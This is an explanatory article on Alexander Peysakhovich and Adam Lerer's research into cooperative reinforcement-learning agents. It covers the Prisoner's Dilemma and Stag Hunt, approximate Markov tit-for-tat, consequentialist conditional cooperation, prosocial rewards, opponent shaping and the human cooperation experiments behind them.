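# Alexander Peysakhovich's work on cooperative agents and its place in cooperative AI and multi-agent safety

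## From experiments on human cooperation to learning agents

Alexander Peysakhovich is a behavioral economist who moved into artificial intelligence and worked on machines that can cooperate with partners whose interests differ from their own. Between 2017 and 2019, he and Adam Lerer, a colleague at Facebook AI Research, built agents that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to play games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. They tried three mechanisms: cooperating only if the partner does, rewarding an agent in training for its partner's gains, and learning a group's customs from a few observed actions. Each had a history in economics, where Peysakhovich had spent years running experiments on human cooperation. The work now counts as part of cooperative AI, a field named in 2020 that studies how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare.

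Peysakhovich moved from Moscow to Philadelphia as a small boy, studied mathematics and economics at New York University, and started a doctorate at Harvard in 2009 intending to do pure theory. According to Pacific Standard's *Alexander Peysakhovich's Theory on Artificial Intelligence*, his advisers Alvin Roth and Drew Fudenberg pushed him toward data instead. His dissertation, dated 2013 in Harvard's DASH repository, opens with an essay on why people punish those who break norms. At Facebook he worked first on the News Feed and then in the AI lab. On a personal page from about 2018, he described his recent research as applying insights from behavioral economics and mechanism design (the design of rules for strategic participants) to the design of artificial agents. He continued this work after 2019, and the bibliography dblp lists a 2020 paper with Lerer and others on coordinating with unfamiliar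 partners.

### Two games and a strategy

In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a deal for testifying against the other. The table below shows the prison sentences in years, taken from DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*. The first number in each entry is yours, and lower is better.

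| | Partner stays silent | Partner testifies |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay silent** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **You testify** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

Testifying ("defecting") shortens your sentence by one year whatever your partner does. The same is true for your partner, so two rational suspects each serve two years, when they would have served one each if both had stayed silent ("cooperated"). Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

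In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or settle for hares, which each can catch alone. The numbers here are gains.

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **You hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If your partner hunts stag, your best choice is to hunt stag too. But both players hunting hares is also an equilibrium, and the better equilibrium, where both hunt stag, is riskier. With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if you think your partner is more than 75% likely to do the same. Players who start out less confident than that drift to hunting hares and stay there. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium, and a good equilibrium can have a small basin.

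Repetition changes the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can now answer today's defection tomorrow. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how a person should behave in such a situation, and the answer he made famous is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy whatever the partner did last. Axelrod credited its success to four properties. It is nice, in that it never defects first, so two tit-for-tat players serve ten years each over ten rounds. It is provokable. Against a constant defector it loses three years in the first round and two in each of the other nine, 21 in all, just one more than a second defector would have served. It is forgiving, since one cooperative move from the partner restores cooperation. And it is clear enough for the partner to work out that steady defection doesn't pay: the constant defector serves 18 years against tit-for-tat,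 a constant cooperator ten. (A partner who knows which round is the last can still cheat in that one, which is why experimenters often end the game at random.)

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, defined "solving" a social dilemma as having these four properties. They also remarked that two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium, because the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always. This is true if players sometimes make mistakes, since a single accidental defection can then set off many rounds of alternating retaliation. If nobody ever makes a mistake, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation earn exactly the same against tit-for-tat, and neither player can gain by switching.

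### What people do in these games

In his own experiments, Peysakhovich studied when people give up something of their own to help others, and whether they do so consistently. In *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (2014), Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand collected thousands of decisions from more than 1,400 people. Those who gave more in one cooperation game tended to give more in others, and scored higher on self-reported and real-effort measures of helping outside the games. The correlation was about as strong between decisions made an average of 124 days apart. Cooperation was not correlated with punishing people who break norms, so willingness to help and willingness to enforce norms seem to be separate traits.

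Even a stable trait can be learned. In *Habits of virtue* (online 2015), Peysakhovich and Rand had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, either long ones, which reward cooperation, or short ones, which don't. Everyone then played one-shot games. People who had played the long games were more generous, but this effect appeared only among those who relied on rules of thumb, not those who deliberated.

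*Cooperating with the future* (2014), with Oliver Hauser, Rand and Nowak, studied cooperation without reciprocity. Five people shared a pool of 100 units and could each take up to 20. If they took no more than half in total, the pool refilled for the next group of five; otherwise later groups got nothing. When people chose individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, mostly because a minority took far too much. When each group voted and the median vote bound everyone, the pool lasted. Voting restrained this minority and reassured people who would hold back only if others did.

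The most contested finding is that people cooperate more, on average, when pressed for time. Rand, Peysakhovich and colleagues reported it in *Social heuristics shape intuitive cooperation* (2014), after pooling 15 of their own time-pressure studies, with 6,910 decisions, and adding a new one. The effect varied a lot between studies. They argued that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so they develop a reflex to cooperate, which deliberation then corrects when selfishness would benefit them more.

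Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, ran a stricter test, with the procedure and main analysis fixed in advance. They repeated one experiment from an earlier paper by Rand, Joshua Greene and Nowak. Peysakhovich was not an author of that paper, but the 2014 paper developed its hypothesis. Twenty-one laboratories tested 3,596 people in groups of four. Each person received $4, or a local equivalent, and chose how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally, so people got back half of their own contribution. Half the participants had to decide within ten seconds and half had to wait at least ten. Counting everyone, contributions were 0.37 percentage points lower under time pressure, with a 95% interval for the difference from −2.60 to 1.86. The same analysis of the original data gives a difference of +8.6 points,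 with an interval that also includes zero.

Among people under time pressure, 65.9% missed the deadline, while only 7.5% of those told to wait failed to do so. The original study had excluded such people, and when Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they found a gap of 10.37 points, compared with 15.31 in the original. But fast deciders tend to be cooperative, so excluding slow deciders from only the time-pressure condition may itself produce a gap. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Rand conceded in reply that the results are compatible with either selection bias or a real effect, and offered further analyses in favor of a real effect.

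When most people fail to follow an instruction, the results understate the effect of following it, but that does not seem to explain why the full effect is missing here. Under time pressure, 34.1% of participants answered within ten seconds, compared with 7.5% of those told to wait, so the instruction moved roughly a quarter of people across the ten-second line. If crossing it raised their contributions by ten points and the instruction did not affect anyone else, the overall average should have risen by nearly three points. The upper end of the interval is below two points, though a smaller effect remains possible.

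Later work hasn't settled the question, but it has made the strong version of the claim harder to defend. Rand's meta-analysis, *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, covered 67 studies and 17,647 participants and favored the hypothesis. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018) tried to fix the compliance problem and also reported support. But the pooled effect depends heavily on six experiments that urged people to follow emotion over reason, and without them no clear effect of intuition remains. The newest meta-analysis, Capraro's *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality* (2024), ties intuition to self-preservation. The intuitive tendencies it lists are avoiding being harmed, avoiding harming others, especially when doing so puts oneself at risk, and disliking having less than others, but they don't include a general impulse to cooperate.

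Peysakhovich and Lerer took two findings from the research on human cooperation: many people cooperate if others do, and the norms people follow depend on where they learned to play. Both findings are more robust than the time-pressure result, which none of their agents depends on.

### Why learning agents end up defecting

In a real dilemma, cooperating takes a series of actions rather than a single labelled choice. In DeepMind's game Gathering, two agents walk around collecting apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. To cooperate, they have to learn to go many moves without shooting each other.

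The formal setting for such problems is the Markov game, played over many steps, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and the next state. It consists of

- a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A_i$ for each player $i$;
- a transition function, giving the probabilities of the next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, a_2)$ for each player.

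A policy $\pi_i$ maps what player $i$ observes to a probability for each available action. $V^i(s, \pi_1, \pi_2)$ is the total reward player $i$ can expect from state $s$ onward under the two policies, with later rewards discounted. Two policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can raise their own $V^i$ by changing only their own policy. Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative if it maximizes the sum $V^1 + V^2$. They call a game a social dilemma if no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, which means that a player who commits to always cooperating can be exploited.

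Researchers usually train agents for games with several players by self-play, in which the agents learn by playing against each other or copies of themselves. This worked very well for backgammon and Go, which are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. All equilibria of such a game are provably worth the same to each player, so if self-play reaches an equilibrium, it is as good as any other. In a social dilemma, some equilibria are better than others, and self-play has no mechanism for steering agents to the better ones.

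Worse, the learning process tends toward the bad outcome. Early in training, both agents act more or less at random, so their behavior doesn't depend much on what the other did before. Against such a partner, defecting in the prison game saves a year every round and brings no later penalty, so both agents learn to defect. After that, reciprocating has no benefit because neither agent has a partner who reciprocates.

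Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this under conditions about as favorable to cooperation as they could arrange. Two agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Each agent remembered only the last pair of moves, and the game began as if both had just cooperated. The policies they could learn included tit-for-tat and two other strategies that sustain cooperation. The researchers varied the temptation to defect while keeping mutual cooperation the most efficient outcome. The agents reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs made cooperating the best choice whatever the partner did, so the game was no longer a dilemma. In laboratory experiments, people do learn to cooperate at payoffs similar to those at which the agents failed to cooperate reliably.

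An agent needs some memory to reward past cooperation, but giving agents memory doesn't remove the equilibrium of constant defection. In biological evolution, a few tit-for-tat mutants can spread through a population of defectors because they lose one round to each defector they meet but gain many rounds of cooperation whenever they meet each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that this doesn't carry over to two agents adjusting to each other step by step, since they have no such population.

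Making learning agents more capable does not reliably make them cooperate either, because the effect depends on the game. DeepMind found that agents in the game Gathering shot each other more as apples grew scarce, and that agents able to carry out more complex strategies shot more at every level of scarcity. In Wolfpack, a hunting game that rewards close coordination, the more capable agents cooperated more.

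### What came over from economics

Much of the research on multi-agent learning at the time, including DeepMind's, was about how an environment shapes the behavior of a whole group of learners. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead asked, as Axelrod had, how one agent should behave when its designer has no control over its partner. Anyone who deploys an agent among other people's agents faces this problem. It led them to make cooperation depend on the estimated value of the partner's actions in one design and on the agent's own past rewards in another.

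They also borrowed the economists' habit of writing concern for others into the utility function. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model of inequity aversion, for example, gives player 1, who receives $x_1$ while the other receives $x_2$, the utility

$$U_1 = x_1 - \alpha \max(x_2 - x_1, 0) - \beta \max(x_1 - x_2, 0),$$

where $\alpha$ measures the dislike of being behind and $\beta$ the dislike of being ahead. Economists fit such terms to what people do. A designer of learning agents can simply put them into the training reward, and Lerer and Peysakhovich used the plainest version, $R_1 + R_2$. They thought the sum reasonable for the symmetric games they studied and doubted that it would always suit others, since people also care about how the gains are divided. Their method allows a designer to swap in a different term, but somebody still has to choose it.

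The remaining borrowed idea is that of a convention, an equilibrium that a group has settled on when several were possible. Driving on the right is no better than driving on the left, but a newcomer who picks the wrong side will crash, however well-meaning. Conventions for splitting the proceeds of cooperation work the same way. On this point Lerer and Peysakhovich cited bargaining experiments that Roth, Peysakhovich's former adviser, had run with colleagues in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. They also cited *Habits of virtue* as evidence that norms can shift even within a laboratory session. An agent trained only against copies of itself gets no information about which convention its future partners follow.

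Peysakhovich presented the program in December 2017 in *Towards cooperative AI*, an invited talk at a workshop on strategic behavior at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to the abstract, the aim was to build agents that are simple to understand, begin by cooperating, try to avoid exploitation and forgive, whether or not they can see everything that happens in the game. The talk came three years before the agenda paper that established cooperative AI as a field. *Towards AI that can solve social dilemmas* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2018), a written overview, explained why social dilemmas are hard for learning agents and proposed a way to measure how well a strategy does in them.

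## Cooperating on condition that the partner does

Tit-for-tat only works when each move is clearly cooperative or uncooperative, but in most Markov games a single move, such as a step to the left, is not clearly either. An agent has to infer from a series of moves whether its partner is cooperating and, if not, decide how long to stop cooperating itself. Lerer and Peysakhovich designed approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) to do both by estimating how much the partner gains from each deviation from cooperative play.

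### How amTFT works

Training consists of two rounds of self-play. In one, each agent receives only its own reward, and the pair learns to defect. In the other, each receives the sum of both rewards, and the pair learns to cooperate. The agent keeps both pairs of policies, including the partner's, so that it can compare a real partner's behavior with them.

It then meets an unknown partner and plays the game once. It starts by cooperating, and at each step it does the following:

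1. It compares the partner's action with the one the cooperative policy would have chosen. If they match, there is nothing to charge.
2. If they differ, it simulates many copies of the game. In half of them the partner takes the action it really took, and in the other half the recommended one. Everyone cooperates from then on. The difference in the partner's average total reward is the estimated gain from the deviation.
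3. It adds this gain to a running debit, $W$.
4. Once $W$ passes a threshold, it defects for $k$ turns, resets the debit to zero and goes back to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

The agent chooses $k$ so that the punishment costs the partner more than the cheating earned:

$$V^2(s, \text{cooperate}) - V^2(s, \text{defect for } k \text{ turns, then cooperate}) > \alpha W,$$

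where $V^2$ is the partner's expected total reward when both players follow the plan in brackets, and $\alpha$ is a multiplier greater than one. (The paper prints the two values in the opposite order, which would require the punishment to benefit the partner.)

In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A partner who cheats once gets 5 instead of 3, so the debit is 2. Each turn of punishment gives the partner 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. With a multiplier of 1.5 and no discounting, the partner has to lose more than 3 in total, so $k$ is 2. A partner who always defects then gets 5, 1 and 1 in every three turns, an average of 2.33, compared with 3 for cooperating. The amTFT agent averages 0.67 against this partner, less than the 1 it would get by always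 defecting, because it offers cooperation again after every punishment.

Computing $k$ matters because one turn of retaliation is often too little. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the same payoffs and considers a partner with a discount factor of 0.6, meaning it values each round's reward at 0.6 times the previous round's. Against tit-for-tat, this partner earns a discounted total of 7.81 by alternating between cheating and cooperating, but only 7.5 by always cooperating. Tit-for-tat deters cheating only if the discount factor is at least 2/3, while "grim trigger", which answers one defection by defecting forever, needs only 1/2. Two turns of amTFT's punishment would reduce this partner's discounted reward by 1.92, slightly less than the 2 it gained by cheating, so deterring it takes three turns, which would reduce its reward by 2.35.

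Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a fully informed partner can do no better than cooperate whenever the amTFT agent is cooperating and defect whenever it is punishing. So if the agents start out cooperating and nothing goes wrong, they cooperate forever. The theorem has four conditions:

- The agent has the exact policies and values, with no noise or approximation.
- Cooperative policies are interchangeable. Any cooperative policy for one player works with any cooperative policy for the other, and they all divide the total in the same way.
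- During a punishment of any length, the partner's best reply is to defect too.
- From every state, permanent mutual defection is worse for the partner than permanent cooperation by more than the largest possible gain from one deviation, divided by the discount factor.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, the last condition requires a discount factor greater than 1/2, the same threshold as for grim trigger. No threat can make a less patient partner cooperate.

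Neural networks don't satisfy the first condition, so the agent tolerates some debit before it reacts. A higher threshold allows for more estimation error but also lets the partner cheat more without being punished. A higher multiplier deters cheating better but makes each false alarm more harmful.

### Results in Coins and Pong

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested amTFT in two games of their own. In Coins, a red and a blue player move around a five-by-five board on which red and blue coins appear. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2. The pair does best if each collects only its own color. The Pong Player's Dilemma changes the scoring of the Atari game so that a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Agents learn the game from the pixels on the screen, and those trained to cooperate hit the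 ball gently back and forth without ever trying to score.

They used three measures. When strategy $X$ meets strategy $Y$, the first player's average score is $S_1(X, Y)$ and the second player's is $S_2(X, Y)$. Pure cooperation is $C$ and pure defection is $D$.

- **SelfMatch** is $S_1(X, X)$, how well the strategy does against itself.
- **Safety** is $S_1(X, D) - S_1(D, D)$, which is negative if a defector can exploit the strategy.
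- **IncentC** is $S_2(X, C) - S_2(X, D)$, which is positive if the partner does better by cooperating.

| Strategy | Coins: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Pure defection | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |

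In Coins, two amTFT agents earn nearly as much as two pure cooperators. A partner earns 65 by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by defecting, while against a pure cooperator it would earn 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting.

Grim trigger failed because this version defected forever as soon as the partner's action differed from the one its own cooperative policy would have taken. Two cooperative agents from separate training runs may take different routes to the same coin, and grim trigger treats the first difference as defection. On average, amTFT does not penalize a different route that leads to the same outcome. Any agent that has to cooperate with partners its designer didn't train will need some tolerance of this kind.

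The Pong figures for amTFT are less reliable. The paper also gives the average score for every pairing of strategies, and calculating from those scores gives a Safety of about −4 and an IncentC of about 0. When the two researchers reran the Pong tournament with the same trained agents for their next paper, Safety was −5.2 and IncentC was 2.6. In every version, a defector takes much less from amTFT than from a pure cooperator, but the reward for cooperating with amTFT in Pong is small at best.

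They also trained a selfish agent from scratch against a fixed amTFT agent. The selfish agent learned to cooperate, and both players scored higher than two selfish learners do when paired together. Learners paired with a pure cooperator or a pure defector learned to grab every coin. This result is better evidence that amTFT is hard to cheat than the tournament was, because the learner was free to look for loopholes. But it comes only from Coins. In Pong, the learner would have had to give weight to rewards far in the future, and the training algorithm was unstable under that condition.

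### Judging the partner by results

amTFT has to see everything its partner does and simulate what would follow. Neither is necessary for consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), which Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) introduced in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*. A CCC agent trains the same two kinds of policy, but during play it looks only at its own past rewards. It cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and defects while it is below:

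$$T = (1 - \alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}.$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and $\rho_{CD}$ is its long-run average reward when it cooperates and the partner defects. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, now sets how lenient the agent is.

The method requires average rewards to converge to a long-run rate that doesn't depend on where the game started. Under this condition, and again assuming that cooperative policies are interchangeable, Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if the partner always cooperates, both players end up with the average rewards of mutual cooperation. They also proved that if the partner's behavior keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold, the partner ends up with no more than it would get from mutual defection.

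A partner whose behavior falls between these two cases can cheat occasionally without being punished. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $\rho_{CC}$ is 3 and $\rho_{CD}$ is 0, so a leniency of 0.1 puts the threshold at 2.7. A partner who cheats in slightly fewer than one round in ten keeps the agent's average above 2.7 and earns almost 3.2 per round. Reducing the leniency leaves less room for such cheating, but ordinary bad luck then triggers more punishments.

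Peysakhovich and Lerer built a game called Fishery to test CCC where amTFT would have trouble. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across it. Young fish, worth 1 point, appear on one side and swim to the other, where they are mature and worth 3. Cooperating means letting the young fish go, and an agent can tell that its partner is cooperating only because mature fish keep arriving. The researchers used simulated games to set the threshold low enough that two cooperators would rarely fall below it by chance. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped letting defectors exploit them.

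In ordinary Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. The researchers then made the penalty random. In this version, called risky Pong, a player who concedes a point loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses nothing. The expected loss is still 2, but a defector can score many times before the victim's rewards fall.

| Strategy | Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC | Risky Pong: SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
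|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In games of 1,000 steps, defectors exploited CCC heavily, and a partner did better by defecting against it than by cooperating. amTFT avoided both problems, but two amTFT agents averaged −3.6, more than halfway from the cooperators' −0.7 to the defectors' −5.8. This is probably because random penalties make the simulated gains noisy, so the agents punish each other even when neither has defected.

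Peysakhovich and Lerer describe amTFT as judging intentions and CCC as judging outcomes. They illustrate the difference with the random Dictator Game, from an experiment by Fiery Cushman and colleagues. One person divides a sum of money by choosing which of two dice to roll. The fair die usually gives an even split and the unfair die rarely does. If someone picks the fair die and it gives an uneven split, CCC would count that person as a defector and amTFT would not. People respond to the outcome of the roll more strongly than an ideal strategy would.

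amTFT measures the expected effect of a partner's action on the partner's own payoff, so "intention" is a loose word for it. An agent that takes the wrong coin by accident gets the same debit as one that planned to. A partner who gives up reward in order to do harm may get no debit, because amTFT counts only gains. CCC would detect the harm, but it threatens only to hold the partner to the payoff of mutual defection, which doesn't deter a partner who doesn't mind losing. Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge that CCC has no general guarantee against partners trying to destroy value. amTFT's theorem doesn't cover such partners either, since it assumes that the partner maximizes their own payoff.

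### Learning to reciprocate

An early objection to amTFT was that its designers had written the reciprocity in by hand. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, argued that this limited how general it could be, and offered a learning rule, LOLA, from which reciprocity emerges. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy as though its partner were a fixed part of the environment. A LOLA agent takes into account that the partner is learning too, and maximizes its own reward after the partner's next update:

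$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \quad \text{where } \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2).$$

The $\theta$s are the parameters of the two policies, and $\eta$ is the size of the partner's learning step. Since that step depends on $\theta^1$, the agent can choose behavior that pushes the partner's learning in a direction that benefits the agent. This is called opponent shaping.

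In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with prison terms of up to three years, two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat and served an average of 1.06 years per round, compared with 1.98 for two ordinary learners. In Coins, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own color, compared with the 50% expected from picking up coins indiscriminately. The share fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer their partner's policy from its behavior.

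LOLA produces reciprocity without anyone specifying what cooperation is, but it requires a lot of information about the partner, including its rewards and how it learns. It also requires a partner that is still learning, whereas amTFT can sustain cooperation within a single game with a partner that never updates.

Shaping also doesn't aim at mutual benefit, because the shaper pursues only its own reward. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, removed LOLA's need for inside knowledge by training a network to produce the agent's learning updates from its own experience alone. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of the resulting agent ended up cooperating in 99.8% of rounds. When paired with an ordinary learner, though, the agent cooperated in only 16.4% of rounds while getting its partner to cooperate in 92.9%. When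 the researchers replayed the games with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match, the partner cooperated only 14.1% of the time, so its earlier cooperation had depended on the agent's behavior changing over time. In Coins, the method didn't learn to shape and behaved like an ordinary learner. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that shaping can also lead language-model agents to mutual cooperation. The outcome therefore depends on the game and the partner. amTFT is designed to give a cooperating partner a fair return, which is a reason for a designer who also cares about the partner to write in reciprocity by hand.

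In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) also aimed for reciprocity but had agents learn what to reciprocate. Their "imitators" get an extra reward for matching the niceness of a selfish learner, the "innovator". In the more general version, a network estimates niceness from how the innovator's actions affect the imitator's future rewards. With four imitators and one innovator, this raised the group's total reward in two five-player games. In one of them, Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. When the researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean and trained several copies of it together without imitators, the copies soon stopped contributing.

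In Coins, the imitators beat selfish agents but fell short of amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues attributed this to amTFT switching sharply between two policies, which makes it easier to learn from than an agent that adjusts gradually. They also named three kinds of game that are hard for amTFT: those it has no model to simulate, those where cooperation is a matter of degree, and those with more than one way to cooperate. Cleanup is an example of the third kind, because the best arrangement has some players cleaning and others eating but doesn't settle who does which. Games with more than two players are also difficult, because withdrawing cooperation to punish one free rider hurts everyone else.

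*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026), by Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, is the most direct successor to amTFT and removes its reliance on the partner's rewards. The agent predicts how the partner will respond to an action, then values the result as if it were in the partner's place. It adds this value to its own to get a cooperative policy, and subtracts it to get a policy that deliberately hurts the partner. It switches to the hurtful policy for a set number of steps when the partner's actions have reduced its reward too much. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two standard learners earned a combined 2 points per round. Replacing one of them with this agent, with both players learning from scratch, raised the combined reward to 5.99 out of a possible 6.

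The method assumes that the partner's position resembles the agent's own. The resemblance needn't be exact, since two such agents also cooperated in matrix games with unequal payoffs. But the method is limited to two players, and switching helped less in a small version of Cleanup. There the agent and a standard learner together earned 16 points with switching and 18 when the agent always cooperated, compared with 14 for two standard learners. These differences are within the noise, but they are consistent with the point that punishment does little in Cleanup, where the pair's main problem is dividing up the work.

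### When agents disagree about what is fair

Every version of amTFT so far assumes that both players mean the same thing by cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich defined cooperation as maximizing the summed payoff and set aside games with several incompatible ways to cooperate. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues studied those games in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). In their simplest case, two players choose between concerts, and neither gets anything if they choose differently.

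| | Partner picks Bach | Partner picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **You pick Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **You pick Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the larger total payoff, and Stravinsky gives more to whoever does worst. Maximizing the total and caring about equality are both reasonable standards, but if one designer trains an agent on the first and another trains an agent on the second, the agents go to different concerts and get nothing, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

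Stastny and colleagues trained amTFT agents with different standards of cooperation, as well as LOLA agents, then paired agents from separate training runs. Cooperation mostly survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. In the bargaining games, it suffered a little when the two agents shared a standard and badly when they didn't. The failure was worse in a modified Coins game, where taking the joint coins gave the highest total but favored one player. An agent whose standard was equality would sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone. amTFT agents whose standard was the total classed some of these moves as defection and punished them, even though the partner was cooperating by its own standard.

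Their remedy gives the agent a list of acceptable standards. If the partner's behavior fits a different standard from the one the agent is using, the agent picks again from its list. It punishes only behavior that it classifies as real defection. In the concert game, coordination then failed only between agents whose lists shared no standard.

This flexibility makes an agent exploitable. An agent that accepts either standard will always end up on the terms of a partner that accepts only one, so each designer has a reason to limit the standards their agent accepts and let the other side adapt. If both do that, the agents again fail to agree. Stastny and colleagues regard this tradeoff between being exploitable and failing to agree as fundamental, and a better estimate of the partner's gains would not remove it.

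## Reaching a better equilibrium: prosocial rewards and learned conventions

Conditional cooperation is a remedy for cheating, but agents can also do badly when nobody has a reason to cheat. Cautious learners can settle for the safe option in the Stag Hunt, and an agent new to traffic can learn to drive on the wrong side of the road. These are problems of equilibrium selection, in which a good outcome would be stable but learning may not reach it. Peysakhovich and Lerer addressed the first problem by changing an agent's training reward, and the second by giving the agent a few examples of what its future partners do.

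### Rewarding an agent for its partner's gains

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, gave an agent the utility

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\,R_i + \alpha\,R_j,$$

where $R_i$ is its own reward, $R_j$ is its partner's, and $\alpha$ now measures how prosocial it is. An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 1$ cares only about its partner. At 0.5 the agent ranks outcomes just as the sum of the two rewards does, but unlike amTFT it has no selfish policy to switch to.

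Take a Stag Hunt in which the stag gores anyone who hunts it alone:

| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **You hunt** | 2, 2 | −4, 1 |
| **You forage** | 1, −4 | 1, 1 |

Suppose you think your partner will hunt with probability $p$. If you are selfish, hunting is worth $2p - 4(1-p)$ and foraging is worth 1, so you should hunt only if $p$ is above 5/6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, two of the payoffs change. Hunting alone rises from −4 to −1.5 because your partner still gets 1. Foraging while your partner hunts falls from 1 to −1.5 because your partner gets gored. You should now hunt if $p$ is above 5/12.

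In general, let $h$ be the reward for hunting together, $m$ for foraging together, $c$ for foraging while the partner hunts, and $g$ for hunting alone. The agent hunts if its belief is above

$$p^* = \frac{(m-g) - \alpha(c-g)}{h+m-g-c}.$$

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that whenever $h > c \ge m > g$, the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows with either player's $\alpha$. They also proved that if one player's $\alpha$ is high enough, learning can end only in joint hunting, even if the other player is selfish. The required $\alpha$ can be extreme. In this example, $p^*$ is $5(1-\alpha)/6$, which reaches zero only when $\alpha = 1$ and the agent no longer cares about its own reward. They used $\alpha = 0.5$ in their experiments because an agent with a higher $\alpha$ may give up more than its partner gains.

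The theorem assumes that players act on their beliefs and adjust them toward what they see. If both start above their thresholds, both hunt, and their confidence only grows. If both start below, both forage for good. If one starts above and the other below, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses its threshold first. If starting beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chances in this example are:

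| Agents with α = 0.5 | Certain to end up hunting | Certain to end up foraging | Depends on who adjusts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 69% | 28% |
| One | 10% | 35% | 56% |
| Both | 34% | 17% | 49% |

Each player earns a higher reward from hunting together than from foraging, so a designer who cares only about their own agent's reward can still have a reason to make that agent prosocial.

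### When one prosocial agent is enough

In experiments with this two-player game, the researchers varied the loss from hunting alone. Making one agent prosocial worked nearly as well as making both prosocial, but neither guaranteed a good outcome.

With five players, the effect depended on who played with whom. Each agent chose one action and played it with all its neighbors. On a star network, where four agents are connected only to a fifth in the center, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group learned to hunt. In a fully connected group, making one agent prosocial had little effect, because under the payoffs above, an agent with one hunter among its four neighbors averages −2.5 by hunting and 1 by foraging.

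The method failed in the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5. Each receives a multiple of the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. Even when all five were prosocial and the multiple was high, they coordinated poorly, probably because any effort above the lowest is wasted, however much a player cares about the others. If the other four choose at random early in training, the chance that all four choose at least 3 is one in sixteen.

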